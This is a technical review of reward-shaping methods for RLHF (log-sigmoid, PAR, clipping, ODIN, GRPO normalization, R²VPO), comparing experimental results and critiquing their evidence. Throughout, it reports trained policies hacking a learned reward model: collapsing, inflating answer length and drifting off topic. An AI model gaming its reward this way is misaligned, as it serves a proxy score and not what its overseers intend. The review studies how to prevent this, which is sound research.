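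With more responses, the shape of the reward matters. Wang and colleagues prove that the best reward between 0 and B is a step, which gives B to every response above a threshold and 0 to every response below it. The threshold equals the average value that the resulting policy achieves. This result assumes that the scores are accurate. If they aren't, a tiny error near the threshold can change the reward by the full amount B. The step also gives the same reward to all responses on the same side of the threshold, even if they differ in quality. Wang and colleagues consider the exact solution too restrictive and relax it. Their experiments steer a fixed model while it generates text, so they do not show how such a reward would behave in RL.

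### The log-sigmoid and combined rewards

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive the log-sigmoid from a definition of success. They call a response good if a judge would prefer it to the reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref). They then aim for a policy proportional to

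π_ref(y|x) · P(good)^(1/β)

If the reward is log P(good), which is the log-sigmoid, then at β = 1 the exponential tilt of the reference policy is the distribution of its responses given that they are good.

Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, the raw scores give the second response 10 times as much weight as the first, although people would probably notice little difference between them and the reward model may not measure that difference reliably. The log-sigmoid gives the second response only 1.01 times as much weight, so most of the incentive goes to improving poor responses.

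With several rewards, the sum of the transformed rewards is the log-probability that a response is good in every respect, because adding the logarithms of probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities. This requires the judgments to be independent of one another for a given prompt and response. For example, suppose one response beats the references 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while another does so 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. The sums of their raw scores are equal, but the transformed rewards favor the first response, which is 1.8 times as likely to be good in both respects (0.81 compared with 0.45).

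Wang and colleagues tested this by training a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO for 20,000 steps at several values of β. For helpfulness, the reference score was the 85th percentile of 64 responses from the starting model. For harmlessness, it was the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". The transformed rewards gave larger improvements at every level of KL. With the raw sum, the policy usually did badly on one of the two qualities, and its results got worse at high KL.

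One of the two evaluations was well suited to the transform because it counted a response as helpful if it beat the starting model's 85th percentile, the same threshold that the transform used. The evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preference dataset, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors.

### Preference as Reward

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, by Fu, Zhao and colleagues, compares most of these transforms directly. It also proposes Preference as Reward (PAR), which averages the centered sigmoid over several reference responses, ten by default. PAR rewards a response with the estimated probability that it beats a response from the starting model, whereas the log-sigmoid uses the logarithm of such a probability.

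The main experiment trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one epoch on about 33,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The reward model ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. The table gives length-controlled win rates, in percent, against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The "best checkpoint" is the checkpoint from that epoch with the highest win rate on a separate test set.

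| Reward | Final checkpoint | Best checkpoint | Final length, relative to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 0.1 | 70.5 | 2.2 |
| Scaling by mean and deviation | 0.03 | 69.9 | 3.5 |
| Clipping at one deviation | 0.0 | 70.6 | 3.4 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 | 72.2 | 1.7 |
| Min-max | 67.0 | 69.0 | 1.3 |
| Centered sigmoid (PAR) | 70.8 | 69.4 | 1.3 |

Three of the policies had collapsed by the end of the epoch. The policy trained on unshaped rewards wrote about "celestial gardens" and "architectural mosaics" when asked for presentation slides about computer chips in aerospace.

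The final win rates range from 0% to 71%, but the best checkpoints all fall between 69% and 72%. Stopping the unshaped run at the right moment would therefore have worked about as well as PAR. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't improve peak performance. Its advantage is that nobody has to find the right moment, which requires a trustworthy judge. (PAR's final checkpoint even beat its best one, because the selection used different prompts, so gaps of a point or two mean little.)

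The experiment also made overoptimization likely. The team tuned the hyperparameters so that the proxy reward kept growing, and the listed KL coefficient was only 0.005. At that value, PAR's B/β bound on the optimum is 200 nats, which is too loose to explain why the policy didn't overoptimize.

PAR kept its high win rate over two epochs, but min-max rescaling and WARM did not. WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, had reached 60.7% after one epoch. PAR also kept its win rate in two of three further combinations of model and dataset. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a dataset of conversations about helpfulness, its win rate stayed above 60% from step 10,000 to step 30,000, but the policy showed signs of reward hacking near the end. The same judge model was used for win rates during training and on the benchmarks, and no policy had more than 8 billion parameters.

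### Fixed and moving limits

Fu and colleagues found that capping rewards at 5 kept the proxy reward lower and made the win rate decline less. A lower ceiling strengthened both effects. In the main comparison, win rates started to fall once the proxy reward reached about 6, so a ceiling of 5 removed the incentive to reach that level.

Running clipping also limits the reward, yet it led to complete collapse. The experiments don't isolate the reason, but the formula suggests that it collapsed because the limits move with the policy's scores. When scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, a score above 2 earns no extra reward. As the policy's scores move toward 2, the running mean rises, which raises the upper limit. Once scores average 5 with the same standard deviation, the limits are 3 and 7, so the policy is rewarded for the full increase when a score rises from 5 to 6.

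The success of min-max rescaling is harder to explain, since scaling by mean and standard deviation is also linear and failed. The size of the divisor probably matters. Among 10,000 normally distributed scores, the gap between the lowest and the highest is nearly eight standard deviations, so at the same β, dividing by that gap shrinks the reward about eight times as much as dividing by the standard deviation. If the code keeps the old extremes, the divisor also grows as the policy reaches higher scores. Min-max rescaling may therefore have worked mainly by making the KL penalty stronger relative to the reward.

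A stronger penalty probably doesn't account for all of PAR's benefit. A run with unshaped rewards and β = 0.1 reached a proxy reward similar to PAR's but a lower win rate. This suggests that the shape of the reward matters too, although the comparison covers only one value of β.

Fu and colleagues also conclude that a reward should rise steeply at first and then level off gradually. They found that sigmoid-like functions worked better when centered on a reference score, and one reference response per prompt was about as good as ten. They tried σ(3(z − 3)), where z is the centered score. Its slope at the starting point, z = 0, is 0.0004, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary sigmoid, and it is steepest at z = 3 instead of z = 0. The policy trained with this function improved slowly and later hacked the reward.

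The log-sigmoid may have done worse than PAR partly because it levels off at higher scores. If scores have a standard deviation of 2, the 85th percentile is about 2 points above the average. For a response 5 points above the average, a log-sigmoid centered at that percentile still has a slope of 0.05, about eight times that of a sigmoid centered on the average.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *ODIN* that fixed limits need tuning. They trained the chat model Vicuna-7B, clipping rewards to between −c and c before subtracting the KL penalty, and used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' responses with the starting model's. Because judges and reward models both tend to favor long answers, they compared settings at similar response lengths. Some values of c beat no clipping, but limits of ±1 could prevent the policy from learning from better responses. With reward clipping on, changing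 the KL coefficient β made little difference near the starting length.

ODIN corrects the reward model itself by giving it separate outputs for length and quality, and RL uses only the quality output. This nearly removed the correlation between reward and length, and it beat clipping and length penalties in the paper's tests. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, however, PPO with such a reward model ended with a win rate of 0% and responses four times as long as the starting model's.

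### The critic explanation

Fu and colleagues also argue that bounding rewards helps PPO's critic, which learns to predict returns by minimizing squared error. Very large rewards make returns vary more, so they are harder to predict. Poor predictions make the advantage estimates unreliable, which leads the policy to take steps that are too large. In their runs, the critic's loss was lower and steadier with PAR than with unshaped rewards.

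The critic's squared error depends on the reward scale, so a lower loss doesn't prove that the critic predicts better. Dividing all rewards by 10 would cut the loss by a factor of 100 even if the predictions were no better relative to the rewards. Scaling by mean and deviation also keeps the typical size of the rewards steady, yet the run that used it collapsed. An unstable critic may have contributed to the collapse, but the comparison doesn't show that it was the main cause.

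The theory behind the explanation is also weak. One theorem bounds the variance of the return by 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor on later rewards, but the experiments used γ = 1, which makes the bound infinite. A more useful bound is 0.25, the maximum variance of a single final reward between 0 and 1. According to another theorem, the sigmoid minimizes the variance of the gradient estimate among similar curves. The proof depends on the sigmoid having the lowest average squared reward, but for normally distributed scores, the flatter curve σ(z/2) has a lower average (0.26) than σ(z) (0.29).

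### Why shaping matters less in GRPO

GRPO standardizes rewards within each group, so rescaling them by min-max or by mean and standard deviation leaves its advantages unchanged, but a sigmoid changes them. In Fu and colleagues' GRPO runs with Gemma2-2B, PAR was slightly better than the unshaped reward late in training, before performance declined. The proxy reward fell along with the win rate in every version, so they saw no reward hacking.

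GRPO also undoes much of the sigmoid's flattening. Suppose five responses score 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the reference scores 0. The sigmoid turns these into rewards between 0.993 and 0.9999. GRPO subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation of 0.0024, which gives advantages of −1.88, −0.15, +0.49, +0.73 and +0.81. The differences among the best responses are smaller than without the sigmoid, but the overall update is still full-sized. Capping the scores at 5 would instead give all five the same reward and an advantage of zero.

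Fu and colleagues attribute the absence of reward hacking in GRPO to its normalization, but scaling rewards by their mean and standard deviation didn't prevent reward hacking in PPO. GRPO also lacks a critic and applies the KL penalty differently, and either could explain the difference.

### Ratio clipping

PPO's ratio clipping limits each update but doesn't cap the reward or the total drift. Even within a batch the limit isn't strict, because updates from other tokens can keep raising a token's probability after its ratio passes 1.2 and it stops contributing to the gradient.

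*ODIN* (Chen et al.) provides some evidence on whether this helps against overoptimization, using clipping widths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Without reward clipping, narrower widths improved the best win scores at a given length by about 2.5 points, equivalent to seven or eight more net wins on 300 prompts. With reward clipping, the pattern disappeared, and 0.1 and 0.4 both did better than 0.2.

They also varied how many responses the policy generated before each round of updates. With 32 responses and a batch size of 32, the policy makes one update on fresh samples, so every ratio is exactly 1 and ratio clipping has no effect. Near the starting length, this setting gave better win scores than generating 64 or 256 responses at a time. The larger settings also tended to make responses longer. Using fresh samples may therefore matter more than the clipping width.

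Ratio clipping also treats rare and common tokens unequally. Raising a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 reaches the ratio limit of 1.2 and moves the policy by a KL of 0.02 nats. Raising another's from 0.001 to 0.0012 reaches the same limit but moves the policy by only 0.00002 nats. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) argues that clipping therefore suppresses rare but valuable reasoning steps. Its method, R²VPO, replaces clipping with a penalty of λ(ρ − 1)² for each token, where ρ is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. The average of (ρ − 1)² is the variance of the ratio, and for small updates, half of this variance approximates the KL between the old and new policies. In the first example, the variance is 0.04, and half of it matches the KL of 0.02 nats.

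The penalty multiplies each token's gradient by A − 2λ(ρ − 1), where A is the advantage and ρ is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, instead of cutting the gradient off at a fixed ratio. The paper describes this as a soft brake that preserves the direction of the update, but the direction reverses when ρ is large enough. With an advantage of 1 and λ = 0.04, the value used in the experiments, this happens only when a token has become more than 13.5 times as likely. The penalty does little to limit decreases in probability, since it weakens the update for a token with an advantage of −1 by at most 8%.

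The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent. The version with replay reuses responses from up to four earlier rounds.

| Method | 1 billion | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.0 | 29.2 | 55.0 |
| GRPO with a higher upper limit | 28.0 | 30.9 | 57.5 |
| R²VPO, fresh samples | 27.8 | 29.5 | 57.6 |
| R²VPO, with replay | 28.2 | 34.2 | 56.3 |

With fresh samples, R²VPO did no better overall than GRPO with a higher upper limit, which is a much simpler change. Replay clearly helped the 1.5-billion-parameter model and roughly halved the number of new responses needed to match GRPO's best accuracy. It made little difference to the smallest model and did worse than fresh samples for the largest. All the runs used rule-checked answers and no KL penalty toward the reference policy, so they test how stable and efficient the updates are, not whether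 a ratio-variance penalty would delay overoptimization against a learned reward model.
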